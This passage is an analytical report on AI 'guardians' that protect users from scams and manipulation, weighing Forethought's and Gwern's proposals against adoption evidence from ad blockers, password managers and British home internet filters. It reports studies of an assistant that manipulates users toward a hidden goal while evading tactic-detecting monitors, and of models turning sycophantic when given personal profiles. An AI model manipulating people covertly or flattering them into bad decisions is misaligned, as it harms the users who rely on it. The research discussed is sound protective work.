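Forethought's guardian monitors its user's own actions for anything "risky, wasteful, unkind, or misaligned with your stated values". One of the first products Forethought suggests is an email plug-in that detects an angry draft and proposes waiting, rewriting it or asking someone else to look at it.

The design could also protect people from manipulation. Suppose a woman has been chatting for five weeks with a man she met online. One night he tells her that a trading opportunity closes in 20 minutes, and she types "All right, I'm moving the savings over now." In Forethought's sketch, her message would pass through three stages before she sent it.

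In the first stage, the helper gathers context about her recent chats, her relationship with the recipient, her calendar and her earlier commitments. The helper might find that she has never met this man, that he first mentioned trading last week, and that in January she promised her sister to talk to her before making any large investment. Forethought wants this information to stay on the user's device where possible.

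The second stage runs a set of risk detectors. These are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Each detects one kind of risk, such as legal, financial, reputational or privacy problems. The financial detector would flag the savings, the deadline and the stranger in her message. Other detectors check for signs that the user is in no state to decide, such as hurry or tiredness, and they would probably flag her message too.

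In the third stage, the helper decides how strongly to intervene. It can do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a gentle question, give an explicit warning with its reasons or, optionally, alert a trusted person. A slightly rude reply to a colleague might get a visual cue. In the woman's case, the possible loss is large and hard to reverse, so the helper would give a full warning and offer buttons to postpone the transfer or get a second opinion. If she had named her sister as her trusted person, the helper would also alert her sister. Such an alert might have helped the man in Singapore, whose son warned him only after he had invested.

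A filter that looks for manipulative tactics could miss a manipulator that uses none, like the assistant with only a hidden goal in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. A guardian that watches for dangerous actions could still catch a user sending their savings to a stranger, which is equally risky however the stranger asks. This approach would do little about influence that never leads to a visible act, such as a slow change in somebody's political views.

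Forethought's *Design Sketches: Collective Epistemics* (2025) proposes rhetoric highlighting, which fits that problem better. As the user reads, software breaks the text into explicit and implied claims and looks up the works the text cites. Classifiers then search for faults such as selective quotation, loaded language and misused statistics. The software estimates how serious each fault is and highlights those worth the user's attention, with a one-line explanation. DISARM, the interface Smith and colleagues tested, worked in a similar way, but only because the manipulator revealed its own tactics.

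Cost is another problem. Forethought assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour with 20 sentences on each, and that the software consults a language model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each time:

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens an hour

At late-2025 prices, this method would cost at least $1 an hour, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Thousands of readers can share the cost of analyzing a newspaper article, but a private message usually has only one reader, so the method is least affordable in private conversations, where scammers do most of their work.

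### Whether ordinary hardware is enough

Keeping a guardian on the user's own device would protect privacy, but phones and home computers cannot run the strongest models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, which cost just under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. Most people don't own such a card, so their guardians would be further behind an attacker using the newest model.

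Gwern largely accepts this objection, and allows that local models may have a place but calls them a dangerous temptation for designers. Most people don't want to run their own servers, and homes have power cuts, slow connections and burglaries. Gwern instead expects twins to run on dedicated, tamper-proof servers in data centres, with owners connecting over encrypted links. Owners would have to trust that the security worked.

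How much the hardware gap matters depends on the guardian's job. In the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, weak wardens did nearly as well as strong ones, so a small model may be good enough to notice a fraud. It probably would not be enough for Gwern's other aim, a twin that keeps its owner competitive with the newest AI agents.

### Whether a copy would be accurate, or too agreeable

Gwern's case for trusting the twin depends on it being a good copy, and so far the evidence is discouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made twins of Americans by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On a measure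 of accuracy, the twins scored 0.748, the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

More data may not help much. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave people's Facebook posts to four older models and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote the posts. Giving the models more posts did not reliably reduce their errors.

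Both results are consistent with Gwern's essay, which predicts that putting personal information into the model's prompt, as these researchers mostly did, will fail because the model has to learn the person through training. Peng and colleagues also tried a model with extra training on their data, and it did no better than their best prompted version. But they did not train a separate model on years of one person's correspondence, so the study doesn't settle whether that would work. It is more awkward for Gwern that the 500 questions took people almost two and a half hours to answer, because Gwern also plans to use direct questioning for owners who have written little. The twin would, however, choose its questions more carefully.

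A perfect copy would make its owner's mistakes. An exact twin of the man in Singapore would have believed in the AI Robot. Gwern wants the twin to do what its owner would do "but with higher quality", so it would have to share its owner's aims without the loneliness, haste or ignorance that scammers exploit. The essay does not explain how training on the owner's words would separate the aims from these weaknesses. Peng and colleagues found that current twins are better informed and more rational than the people they copy, so a less accurate twin might make a better guardian.

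Personal information can also make a model too agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages designed to make them agree with a user when they shouldn't. Putting a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real chatbot conversations from each of 38 students. Giving models a summary of what a student's conversations revealed increased overly agreeable answers to requests for personal advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. A guardian with this tendency would be least useful to someone who already trusted a fraudster.

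The flattery isn't inevitable, because GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in the same test. A guardian could use one model to judge a message without seeing the user's profile, and a second to word the warning. That might not remove the whole effect, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models also became more agreeable after reading a conversation with somebody other than the user. Personal chat in general seems to encourage agreement.

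### Which of a person's wishes to serve

People often want things that conflict. The woman in the example wants to keep both her savings and the man who is asking for them. At 11:40 at night she may care more about keeping him, but a month later she would probably wish she had kept the money.

Forethought's proposed guardian aims for "endorsement later, not momentary impulse", and developers would measure its success by asking users once they had had time to reflect. But the guardian has to act before users have reflected, so it can only predict what they will endorse. If it predicts wrongly, a computer program will have interfered with an adult's decision about her own life. Forethought accepts that users could find a guardian paternalistic, and it calls similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices "fallen angels".

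Gwern wants the guardian never to steer its owner in a direction that doesn't come from the owner, and to ask when it is unsure what they want. Asking works for a calm person with time to think, but someone in the middle of a scam will tell it to go ahead. Gwern also wants the guardian to help its owner develop their ideals and become more fully themselves, which in practice means favouring some of the owner's wishes over others.

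One answer is to let people set rules in advance. The woman could tell her guardian to put a two-day delay on any transfer above $5,000 to a new contact. The decision would still be hers, but she might loosen the rule over time, as HabitLab's users tended to do with their own restrictions.

The objection is also much weaker for fraud than for other parts of life, because hardly anyone, on reflection, wants to pay for an investment that does not exist. People can reasonably disagree with their earlier selves about a career or a marriage, but a guardian that dealt only with deception could avoid most of the hard cases.

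### Whether people would lose the skill

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) gives some reason to worry about dependence. In its experiment, talking to an AI helped people judge whether news was real. But when they later judged items alone, they had become worse at recognising fakes, though no worse at recognising real news.

That would matter little if the guardian were always available and always right. Most people have lost some skill at mental arithmetic to the calculator, and few regret it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that language models are different because they could weaken many connected abilities at once, including judgement and critical reasoning, without yet being reliable substitutes for them. People could probably manage without the narrow skill of recognising a fake bank email, but losing the much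 broader skill of working out whom to trust would probably matter more.

Gwern's twin is designed to handle everything except a few hard questions a day, so its owner would get less practice. Gwern replies that those questions are the ones worth a person's time. Forethought's helper might teach its user more, because it often asks a question before giving a warning. The misinformation experiment doesn't rule out that possibility, since its AI tried to persuade people instead of getting them to reason for themselves.

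### From power users to everyone

Gwern proposes a start-up that would first sell subscriptions to chief executives, researchers and other heavy users of AI, who would happily pay $1,000 a month for something that made them much more productive. The company would gradually release cheaper versions for everyone else. In the summer of 2026, Gwern was exploring a first prototype, a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's writing, including more than a million chat messages. The prototype would show promise if it could turn a one-sentence idea into an essay that Gwern was willing to publish. None of the tests in the plan measures whether the model can catch a scam or resist an attack.

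Gwern argues that the product would spread, citing falling prices, comparisons with an expensive email program and with Apple's phones, and the expectation that a guardian that worked would need almost no marketing. The point about prices is a good one, since Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If that continued, a guardian that cost $1,000 a month would cost about $100 after two years and $10 after four. But by then it would be four years old and facing new attackers. Gwern argues that defenders have to keep upgrading, in which case the most effective version may stay expensive.

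Even a cheap twin would take effort to set up, because its owner would have to hand over years of messages and answer a lot of questions before it became useful. A chief executive might do this to be more productive, but someone who doesn't work at a computer would gain little except security. The product might also be worse for the people who got it last, because the twins made by Peng and colleagues tended to be less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes.

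Forethought is more doubtful about demand and expects that many people won't care enough to look for these tools. It also concedes that some of the people who would benefit most may be among the least likely to adopt one, because their beliefs are too fixed for them to start using it. Forethought wrote this about a different tool, an AI coach for self-reflection, but it applies at least as well to fraud victims like the man in Singapore.

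Forethought's first suggestion is to start in niches such as finance, law and healthcare, where organisations will pay to avoid costly mistakes. That could fund the software and make it more reliable, but a bank using a guardian to prevent bad trades would be protecting itself rather than its customers. The second suggestion, building guardians into tools people already use, is more promising because nobody has to look for them. Forethought's earlier sketch suggests that experts could use such tools for everyone's benefit, as forecasters do with weather satellites, and that a guardian against manipulation might find a market like that for antivirus software. These are analogies, and neither Gwern nor Forethought provides figures on how any comparable product spread.

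The detailed personal knowledge that makes these guardians attractive takes consent, data and time to collect, so they are hard to turn on for everyone. Basic protection may not require that knowledge. In the user study, the warden more than halved the manipulative assistant's success rate using only the conversation. A general guardian of that kind could be on by default in a messaging or banking app, and people who wanted a personal one could add it later. Forethought considers a similar approach, suggesting that if special tools turn out to be no better than ordinary chatbots, the best strategy may be to influence the companies that make the chatbots. People would then have nothing to install, but those companies would control the guardian.

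## Ad blockers and password managers

Ad blockers and password managers are the closest long-running precedents for a protective tool that people have to install themselves. Both are now built into some browsers and phones, so their history also shows what changes when a protection stops being a separate product.

An ad blocker is usually an extension, a small program that adds a function to a web browser. When somebody opens a news site, the browser sends requests to the site's servers and to many other companies, which supply ads and trackers (code that records what people do online). The ad blocker compares each request with a list of rules and blocks those that match. It can do this using only the request's address, without analyzing the ad's content.

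A password manager stores passwords and fills them in when the user logs in. It can also generate a different random password for each account, so a thief who steals one can't use it anywhere else. Because it links each password to a site's address, it normally won't fill in a bank password on a fake bank page.

### How many people use them

The largest estimate of ad blocking comes from eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, which makes money by letting some ads through to people who use blockers. eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) estimated that 1.1 billion people used ad blockers in the last quarter of 2025, about 30% of everyone online. Since 2023, the number had fallen by 4% on desktop, to 448 million, and grown by 27% on mobile, to 629 million. eyeo counts anyone who has deliberately started using a product with an ad-blocking feature, including some browsers and services that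 reroute internet traffic, so some of these people may have wanted the product for another reason.

Survey estimates of ad blocker use vary with the question asked. eMarketer's *FAQ on ad blocking* cites a January 2024 YouGov survey in which 45% of Americans said they had ever installed or used one. *Password managers are the top tool Americans use to guard their browsing* reports that 28% of 1,000 Americans surveyed by the polling company Verasight in May 2024 said they used one when browsing. eyeo's figure for the United States in 2025 is 33%, although its report attributes that number to a consumer survey in one place and to measurements of website traffic in another. eMarketer also cites a worldwide survey in which 21% of consumers used ad blockers regularly and another 11% used them occasionally. Between a fifth and a third of people therefore seem to use ad blockers regularly.

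The definition matters even more for password managers. In the Verasight poll, 35% of Americans said they used one. But Charnsethikul, Fattepurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Replication*, found a rate of 94% among 437 students and employees of the University of Southern California in the autumn of 2025. People at a university aren't typical of the population, and only about 5% of the employees emailed gave a usable response. But the gap is probably due more to the study's definition, which explicitly included the managers built into browsers and phones. Many people use these without thinking of them as password managers. An American survey in *Password Manager Industry Report and Market Outlook (2023-2024)* listed password managers and saving passwords in a browser separately, and 34% of people chose the first while 27% chose the second.

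### A daily nuisance and a rare loss

People install the two tools for different reasons. Dislike of ads seems to be the main motive for ad blocking, according to *How Does the Adoption of Ad Blockers Affect News Consumption?* (2020). Anyone who installs a blocker sees the benefit on the next page they open. A password manager's main security benefit, preventing break-ins, is invisible to the user.

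Even having data stolen doesn't seem to create much demand for password managers. In an older Pew Research Center survey, 63% of Americans who had experienced data theft kept track of their passwords mainly in their heads, and only 15% used a password manager at all.

Password managers spread anyway, largely because they are convenient. At the University of Southern California, 80% of users wanted the software to fill in passwords and 77% wanted it to remember them, while 60% mentioned secure storage. Coverage was almost complete, but users missed a good part of the possible protection. Only 26% regularly let the software generate passwords, and the median participant had a unique password for just 40% of their accounts. Many preferred to memorise passwords for accounts they considered important or used often.

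A filter against manipulation resembles a password manager more than an ad blocker, because its user can't tell whether it prevented a fraud or nobody attempted one. It may be even harder to sell than a password manager. Ad blockers remove ads and password managers make logging in faster, but the wardens in the experiments added messages, some of them false alarms.

Developers could combine the filter with a benefit people notice, such as blocking the nuisance calls that made Gwern's great-aunt stop answering her phone. But people who install a tool for convenience may use only the convenient part, so the protection would have to work without extra steps, as a password manager does when it leaves the login box empty on a fake page. A feature that people have to choose to use each time, like the password generator, would probably protect them much less.

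### Why people refuse or give up

Distrust is a common reason for avoiding password managers. *Online Authentication Habits of Indian Users* (2025) surveyed 90 people, 55 of whom did not use one. Of those 55, 47% said they didn't trust password managers and 38% said they could remember all their passwords. People have good reason to hesitate before giving one program every password, and a user-side agent that reads private messages would require at least as much trust.

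In *Studying the Impact of Managers on Password Strength and Reuse* (2017), 19 of 109 participants had stopped using a password manager. One had found it confusing and feared getting locked out, another had read that attackers could break into it, and a third cancelled when the free trial ended.

People often stop using ad blockers without making any such decision. Meyer (2016), in *Advertisers, Publishers Won't Welcome Latest Ad-Blocking Stats*, reported on an advertising industry survey of 2,049 British adults. A fifth of those who had downloaded an ad blocker no longer used one, and the main reason seemed to be that they had switched to a new device. An opt-in tool can lose even satisfied users this way, because they have to reinstall it on each new device.

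Making a tool free doesn't solve the problem either. The University of Southern California gives all its students and staff a free subscription to 1Password, a stand-alone password manager. Only 35% of the participants surveyed by Charnsethikul and colleagues knew about the offer, and 15% used it. After learning about it from the survey, 24% were interested. The main obstacles included the effort of moving their passwords and worries about losing access later.

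An earlier study had suggested that such an offer would be popular. At George Washington University in 2021, 71% of people who used a password manager, and 56% of those who didn't, said they would be likely to adopt a free stand-alone one. These were different people at a different university, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone failed to do what they had said they would, but it is a good reason to doubt any survey in which people say they would install an AI guardian.

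### Whether ad blocking leaves people better off

Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti tested this in an experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking* (2024). They asked Americans for the smallest payment they would accept to make a four-week change, either removing their ad blocker or installing one for the first time. About half of each group named $20 or less, while some wanted more than $100. The researchers then randomly assigned those who named $20 or less either to make the change or to carry on as before. 370 people finished the experiment.

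Non-users who installed an ad blocker became 0.35 standard deviations less likely to regret their recent purchases and reported fewer negative feelings. Users who removed theirs were less satisfied with their purchases, though this result was only marginally significant. Neither group's spending changed significantly. Slides for a later version of the study, *The Welfare Effects of Advertising Exposure*, show the same pattern for purchases.

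The evidence is fairly weak. The 2024 paper is a preliminary draft that tests about two dozen effects, so one or two could look significant by chance. Only 77 of the 108 people told to install a blocker finished, compared with 104 of the 113 non-users who carried on as before. Several withdrew because they didn't want to install one, even for more money than they had asked for. If the people who dropped out were those who would have liked a blocker least, the benefits look larger than they are.

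The follow-up results are more relevant to defaults. Two weeks after the experiment ended, many people still had whatever setting the researchers had given them. The effect appeared in both groups but was much larger among those who had installed a blocker, which suggests that they had come to like it and were not just slow to change. Yet the payment people demanded for the next four weeks did not change significantly. Installing the tool for people seems to have been more effective at keeping them protected than showing them its benefits was at making them value it more.

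Two much larger experiments suggest that people don't mind ads on Facebook very much. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, gave 1,810 American users a browser extension that hid most ads for some of them. Cutting ads by 82% increased time on the site by only 6% and didn't change how much people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used a nine-year experiment in which Facebook withheld ads from a random group of users. Across 53,083 people, this group valued Facebook about as much as users who saw ads did.

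These results are consistent with the findings on purchases, because people can value a site equally with and without ads and still buy things they regret. But the results weaken the idea that removing a nuisance is enough to make a tool popular. A larger trial, registered in *Advertising and the Cost of Search* (Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo, 2026), may provide stronger evidence. It compares ad blocking, tracker blocking and ordinary browsing over three months, with 1,200 planned participants, but its results are not yet published.

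### What building them in changed

More people used built-in password managers than stand-alone ones in all three groups with comparable figures. The table shows the share of participants who used each kind, and people could use more than one.

| Participants | In the browser | In the phone's or computer's operating system | Stand-alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington University, 2021 | 60% | 31% | 18% |
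| University of Southern California, 2025 | 77% | 69% | 45% |
| 90 Indian users, published 2025 | 20% | 29% | 6% |

The rise between the two American universities is partly due to a change in the survey. Charnsethikul and colleagues asked about each method separately, which probably reminded people of ones they would otherwise have left out. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

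Help Net Security's *Never use your master password as a password on other accounts* reports that Google's and Apple's password managers are the most popular because they are "built-in, practical and free". A browser also offers to save a password just after the user types it, when the benefit is obvious. This is closer to a prompted choice than to a true default, but it means people don't have to look for the software. A messaging app could similarly offer protection when a stranger first writes to its user.

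Ad blocking has not followed the same path. Brave, a browser that blocks ads by default, has passed 100 million users, according to eMarketer, but people have to choose Brave before its default protects them. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) observed that browsers specialising in privacy and ad blocking had not won large market shares, and that a platform's business model may influence whether it blocks ads by default.

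Chrome probably includes a password manager but doesn't block all ads by default mainly because of Google's business interests. Google loses nothing when Chrome remembers a password, and the user becomes less likely to switch browsers. Blocking all ads by default would damage Google's main business. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox, whose makers depend less on selling targeted ads, block many trackers by default. By the same reasoning, a platform might include a filter against outside scammers but not one that warned users about the platform's own agent.

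Default blocking also makes the adoption figures harder to interpret. eyeo found that the number of ad-block users in richer countries had fallen by 14% since 2023, while more browsers there had begun to block ads by default. Because eyeo counts only people who took some action, part of the decline may be people who no longer needed to.

### How websites and advertisers responded

Websites can detect an ad blocker by having the page request a file from a "bait" address that looks like an ad server. If the request fails, the visitor is probably using a blocker. Some sites then refuse entry, while others ask the visitor to make an exception or pay, as *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) describes.

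Such walls can backfire. *A field study on the impact of the counter ad-blocking wall strategy* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with a large global publisher. A wall reduced readers' overall engagement compared with a softer approach that let some ads through the blocker, mainly because many readers left instead of exempting the site from their blocker. Light users were more likely to be put off than heavy ones. A site that people can't easily replace, such as their bank's or employer's, would have more leverage to demand that they turn off an AI agent.

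The softer approach relies on a deal between blockers and advertisers. In 2011, Adblock Plus began letting through ads that met its "Acceptable Ads" standard. *Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements* (Walls, Kilmer and colleagues, 2015) describes how some ad networks and publishers pay for this. The setting is on by default, and eyeo reports that 96% of users have it on, although a note on its methods gives the share who turn it off as 6%, not 4%. Through this default, an ad-blocking company now shows ads to more than 400 million people.

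Those ads may be worse than the ones people see without a blocker. Roongta, Jose and colleagues (2025) found 13.6% more problematic ads with Adblock Plus's default setting than with no blocker. The sample was more than 1,200 ads seen in the United States and Germany, according to NYU Tandon's *Ad blockers may be showing users more problematic ads, study finds*. In a poster by Roongta and colleagues, the problematic share rose from 23% to 40% in the United States and from 34% to 39% in Germany. These are shares of the ads that appeared, so an Adblock Plus user who sees far fewer ads could still see fewer problematic ones in total.

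The researchers suggest two explanations. Ad networks may choose worse ads when they can't track the user, or they may deliberately treat privacy-conscious people differently. Either would be a problem for a user-side agent, because the protection itself would change what the user receives.

Enforcement of the standard is imperfect too. About 10% of the websites that say they comply run ads that break it, according to NC State's *Study Finds Flaws in Tools Used to Enforce Online Ad Standards*.

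A more basic problem is that the standard covers only an ad's size, format, placement and behaviour, so a small, quiet ad can meet it and still lead to a page that deceives people. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) studied ads that lead to deceptive pages disguised as news articles. The advertising companies Taboola and Outbrain served about 95% of them, but some also got through Google's and Microsoft's networks. An agent that accepted payment to let "acceptable" persuasion through would need a standard for honesty, which is much harder to write than one for banner size.

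### Chrome's new rules for extensions

Browser extensions can do only what the browser's maker allows. In November 2018, Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions, and it later aimed to finish the changeover by June 2025. Google earns much of its money from ads, so makers of ad blockers suspected that it wanted to weaken their products.

The old rules let an ad blocker inspect each request as the browser made it and decide whether to stop it. Under the new ones, the blocker gives Chrome a list of filtering rules in advance and Chrome does the blocking. Chrome also limits the filtering rules built into extensions to 330,000 across all the extensions a person has, and suspends an extension's background program when it is idle. Google's stated reason was security. An extension that can inspect all of a user's traffic can steal passwords, and some extensions had turned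 malicious.

The new versions of popular ad blockers seem to work about as well as the old ones. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared old and new versions of four popular ad blockers on 114 websites. On average, the new versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads and 1.6 more trackers per site, and neither difference was statistically significant. The new versions more often left visible gaps where ads had been. Two further samples of websites gave similar results.

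The test was too imprecise to rule out a loss of about half a blocked ad per page, and the median blocker stopped only slightly more than two ads per page. It left out video ads and any site that tried to stop ad blockers, which is where the freedom to react quickly would matter most. It also can't rule out later rule changes, or that rising development costs will drive some blockers out.

The good result also took years of work. AdGuard converted its rules to Google's format, and Adblock Plus tested its software by repeatedly putting its background program to sleep. Google raised the limit on rules after developers complained. The maker of uBlock Origin released a separate extension, uBlock Origin Lite, for the new system. In August 2024, while the original still worked, it had more than 34 million Chrome users and Lite had just over 300,000. People who wanted to stay with uBlock on Chrome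 had to opt in again by installing the replacement.

Google's security argument applies even more strongly to user-side agents. An agent that can read all of someone's messages to protect them can also be used against them, so browser and phone makers have good reason to restrict it. They can also cite security when they are protecting their own business, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive is behind a restriction. Similar disputes over AI shopping agents have already reached the courts.

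Ad blockers coped with Manifest V3 because ads usually come from known addresses, which fit on a list. Manipulation is in the words, and nobody can list manipulative sentences in advance. Chrome still lets extensions read the text of a page, and the checker that Elangovan and colleagues tested relied on this. If Google withdrew that permission, a warden couldn't fall back on a list as ad blockers did. Phones are already more restrictive, because one app generally can't read another app's messages unless the operating system allows it.

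Adblock Plus (2026) reports that AI assistants have begun to show ads without revealing how they choose them. An ad blocker can remove an ad that loads from a separate address, but when an assistant recommends a product within its own answer, there is no separate request to block. Only a tool that read and judged the answer could help, and it would need permission from whoever controls the app.

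## Home internet filters in Britain

The histories of ad blockers and password managers suggest that defaults matter, but the two tools are too different to measure the effect. Home internet filters in Britain allow a closer comparison. From 2013, the country's four largest broadband companies offered customers a filter for websites unsuitable for children, but asked in different ways whether they wanted it. By June 2015, between 6% and 14% of customers at three of the companies had the filter on, compared with between 30% and 40% at Sky, which switched it on for many customers who ignored the question.

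### What customers saw

The government announced its agreement with BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media in July 2013, according to SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* (2014), which summarises a report by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom. Each company would offer new customers a filter by the end of the year. The filter runs in the company's network, so it covers every device on the home connection without anyone installing anything. It sorts websites into categories and blocks the categories the household has selected. All four filters could block pornography, violence, hate, crime, drugs, file sharing, and suicide and self-harm.

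While setting up their connection, new customers saw a screen that described the filter and offered to turn it on, with that option already ticked. Anyone who just clicked "next" would get the filter, according to a government press release, *Parents unaware of internet filters, says report* (2014), and only the adult account holder could change the settings. The companies also promised to ask all existing customers about the filter by the end of 2014, with a question they could not skip.

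This is a prompted choice with one answer already selected, but people easily mistook it for an opt-out. Claire Perry, an MP who had chaired an inquiry into protecting children online, promised that "if you do nothing, the parental filters will come pre-ticked". ISPreview's *Big UK ISPs Clarify the Confusion Over Network Level Internet Filters* (2013) reported that many people took this to mean the companies would turn the filters on by default. A pre-ticked box adds filters only for people who click past it or accept the suggestion, and anyone who reads the question and doesn't want a filter can easily untick it. Automatic activation also reaches people who never look at the question.

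### How many customers had the filter

The table combines Ofcom's figures for new customers, from ISPreview's *UK ISP Adult Internet Website Blocking Report Finds Limited Take-up* (2014), with its figures for all customers, from ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015). The last column draws on Choose's *Parental controls for all following Sky decision?*, which swaps TalkTalk's and Virgin's 2015 figures. The BBC's *Porn filters not widely used in UK says Ofcom* agrees with ISPreview.

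| Company | New customers who took the filter, reported July 2014 | All customers with the filter, June 2015 | How it approached existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 5% | 6% | Pop-ups when they logged in to their accounts, and messages in the browser |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12% | A pop-up that stopped them browsing until they answered |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% | A pop-up when they tried to open a site that the strictest settings would block |
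| Sky | 8% | 30–40% | Emails, then automatic activation if they didn't reply |

The 2014 percentages cover only new customers, while the 2015 percentages also include millions who had been customers for years. TalkTalk's share therefore did not fall from 36% to 14%.

A failure to ask customers doesn't seem to explain the low figures for 2015. In July of that year, a minister told Parliament that over 95% of the four companies' customers had made a choice or had filters applied to their accounts (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2015). The minister was relying on information the companies had given the government.

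### What Sky did differently

Sky launched its filter, Broadband Shield, in November 2013. A year later, only 3% of its existing customers had switched it on, according to Advanced Television's *Sky Broadband Shield now default* (2015). Sky had emailed customers to ask whether they wanted it, and fewer than 5% had engaged.

In January 2015, Sky began emailing everyone who had joined before the launch and hadn't yet made a choice. This time, it told them that the filter would come on if they didn't respond. The first time someone tried to open a blocked site, the account holder could change the settings or turn the filter off. Sky (2015) reported that by July, around 70% of these customers had kept the filter and only 27 of them had phoned for help.

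The 70% consisted of about 62% who had parental controls and 8% who had chosen the "18" setting, which blocks only sites that spread malicious software or steal passwords. The other 30% had turned everything off. Offering a weaker setting therefore kept some protection running for about a fifth of the people who rejected the parental controls.

This before-and-after comparison is better evidence than the gap between Sky and its competitors, because it involves one company, one product and largely the same customers. Fewer than 5% engaged when customers who did nothing got no filter, but about 70% ended up with some protection once customers who did nothing got one. That difference is larger than the one automatic enrolment made in the American pension plan.

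Sky's overall figure was lower, at 30% to 40%, because people who had joined since November 2013 had only been asked the question during set-up. If half of Sky's customers had been in the automatic group and 62% of them had kept parental controls, while 8% of the rest had chosen the filter, the overall share would have been 35%. Sky then turned the filter on automatically for the remaining customers who hadn't turned it on, and for all new customers from 2016. Its policy director told the House of Lords Communications Committee's inquiry *The Internet* (2018) that the filter was still on by default.

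Sky and its critics drew different conclusions from these numbers. In December 2015, Sky (2015) argued that people wanted filtering but were in a rush or distrusted pop-ups, so missed the chance to turn it on. Choose pointed out that only 1% had made the settings stricter and the vast majority had left them unchanged, which could mean that many had never thought about the filter.

Households that kept the filter tolerated it but did not necessarily want it. Sky's standard setting allowed adult sites after 9pm, so it restricted adults much less than a permanent block would have. A household that never tried to open a blocked site during the day might never have seen the offer to turn the filter off.

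### Other explanations for the gap

In a 2012 press release, TalkTalk cited official statistics showing that only 38% of British households had dependent children. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Netizens Unmoved by ISP-level Porn Filters* noted that Ofcom didn't report how many of the customers asked had children. Homes without children to protect could account for much of the refusal at every provider, but they can't explain why take-up changed so much among Sky's own customers. They also can't fully explain BT's 5% take-up, which was far below the share of homes with children.

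Sky's success looks less impressive because its high coverage included many homes without children. If 38% of the customers it contacted had children, then at least 24 in every 100 homes had no children but kept the parental controls.

Many Virgin customers never saw the question. An engineer usually set up the connection and, Virgin believed, often skipped the filter screen, according to the BBC's *New broadband users shun UK porn filters, Ofcom finds*. Only about 35% of new customers got the choice. If the 4% was a share of all new customers, roughly 12% of those who saw the question said yes. But ISPreview, reporting on a later Ofcom survey, describes the 4% as a share of customers who received the offer, in which case the skipped screens don't explain the low figure. BT and Sky had similarly low figures without skipped screens.

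TalkTalk's 36% is harder to interpret. The company had sold itself as the safe choice for families since launching its filter in May 2011, so it may have attracted more parents. ISPreview reports that take-up of the filter was 20% before TalkTalk introduced the compulsory question. *Ofcom report shows consumers don't want filters*, by the Open Rights Group, which campaigns against internet censorship, attributes the rise to 36% to the pre-ticked box. TalkTalk also told the BBC that the pre-ticked box led many users to leave the filter on.

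However, TalkTalk had reported in a 2012 press release that one in three new customers already turned the filter on when asked. If so, the later change added only about 3 percentage points, not 16. The two starting figures may cover different groups of customers, or TalkTalk may have chosen the more flattering one for its press release.

### Why the ticked box did so little

According to SCL's summary of Ofcom's report, all four companies used a pre-ticked box. If that is true of BT and Sky, more than nine in ten of their new customers actively rejected the filter. There is some reason to doubt it, because TalkTalk credited its pre-ticked box for doing better than the others, and Sky later described its competitors' approach as "opt-in". Even if only TalkTalk pre-ticked the box, its gain of 3 to 16 points was much smaller than the change Sky achieved by turning the filter on automatically.

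The difference makes sense if most people didn't care much about the filter. A compulsory question makes them think about it briefly, and those with no use for it say no. If the filter is already on, the same people have to notice it and care enough to turn it off. People with only a weak preference could therefore account for much of both the low and high numbers, though Open Rights Group took the low numbers as evidence of public opposition to filtering and Sky took its high number as evidence of demand.

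A pre-selected answer can matter more in other settings. Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which children signed up to a mock social media platform. When the option not to recommend harmful content was already selected, 69% kept it, and defaults influenced their choices more than anything else the trial tested. But the children didn't have to live with the resulting feed, whereas British adults were deciding what they could see at home.

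If a company asked people during phone set-up whether they wanted a scam-detecting agent, very few could therefore end up with it, even with "yes" already ticked. The company might do better than the broadband companies did, because anyone can be scammed, while most homes had no children. But people who think they would never fall for a scam may still consider the offer irrelevant. If the agent came on automatically, they would keep it unless they found it annoying enough to remove.

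### Use among parents since 2015

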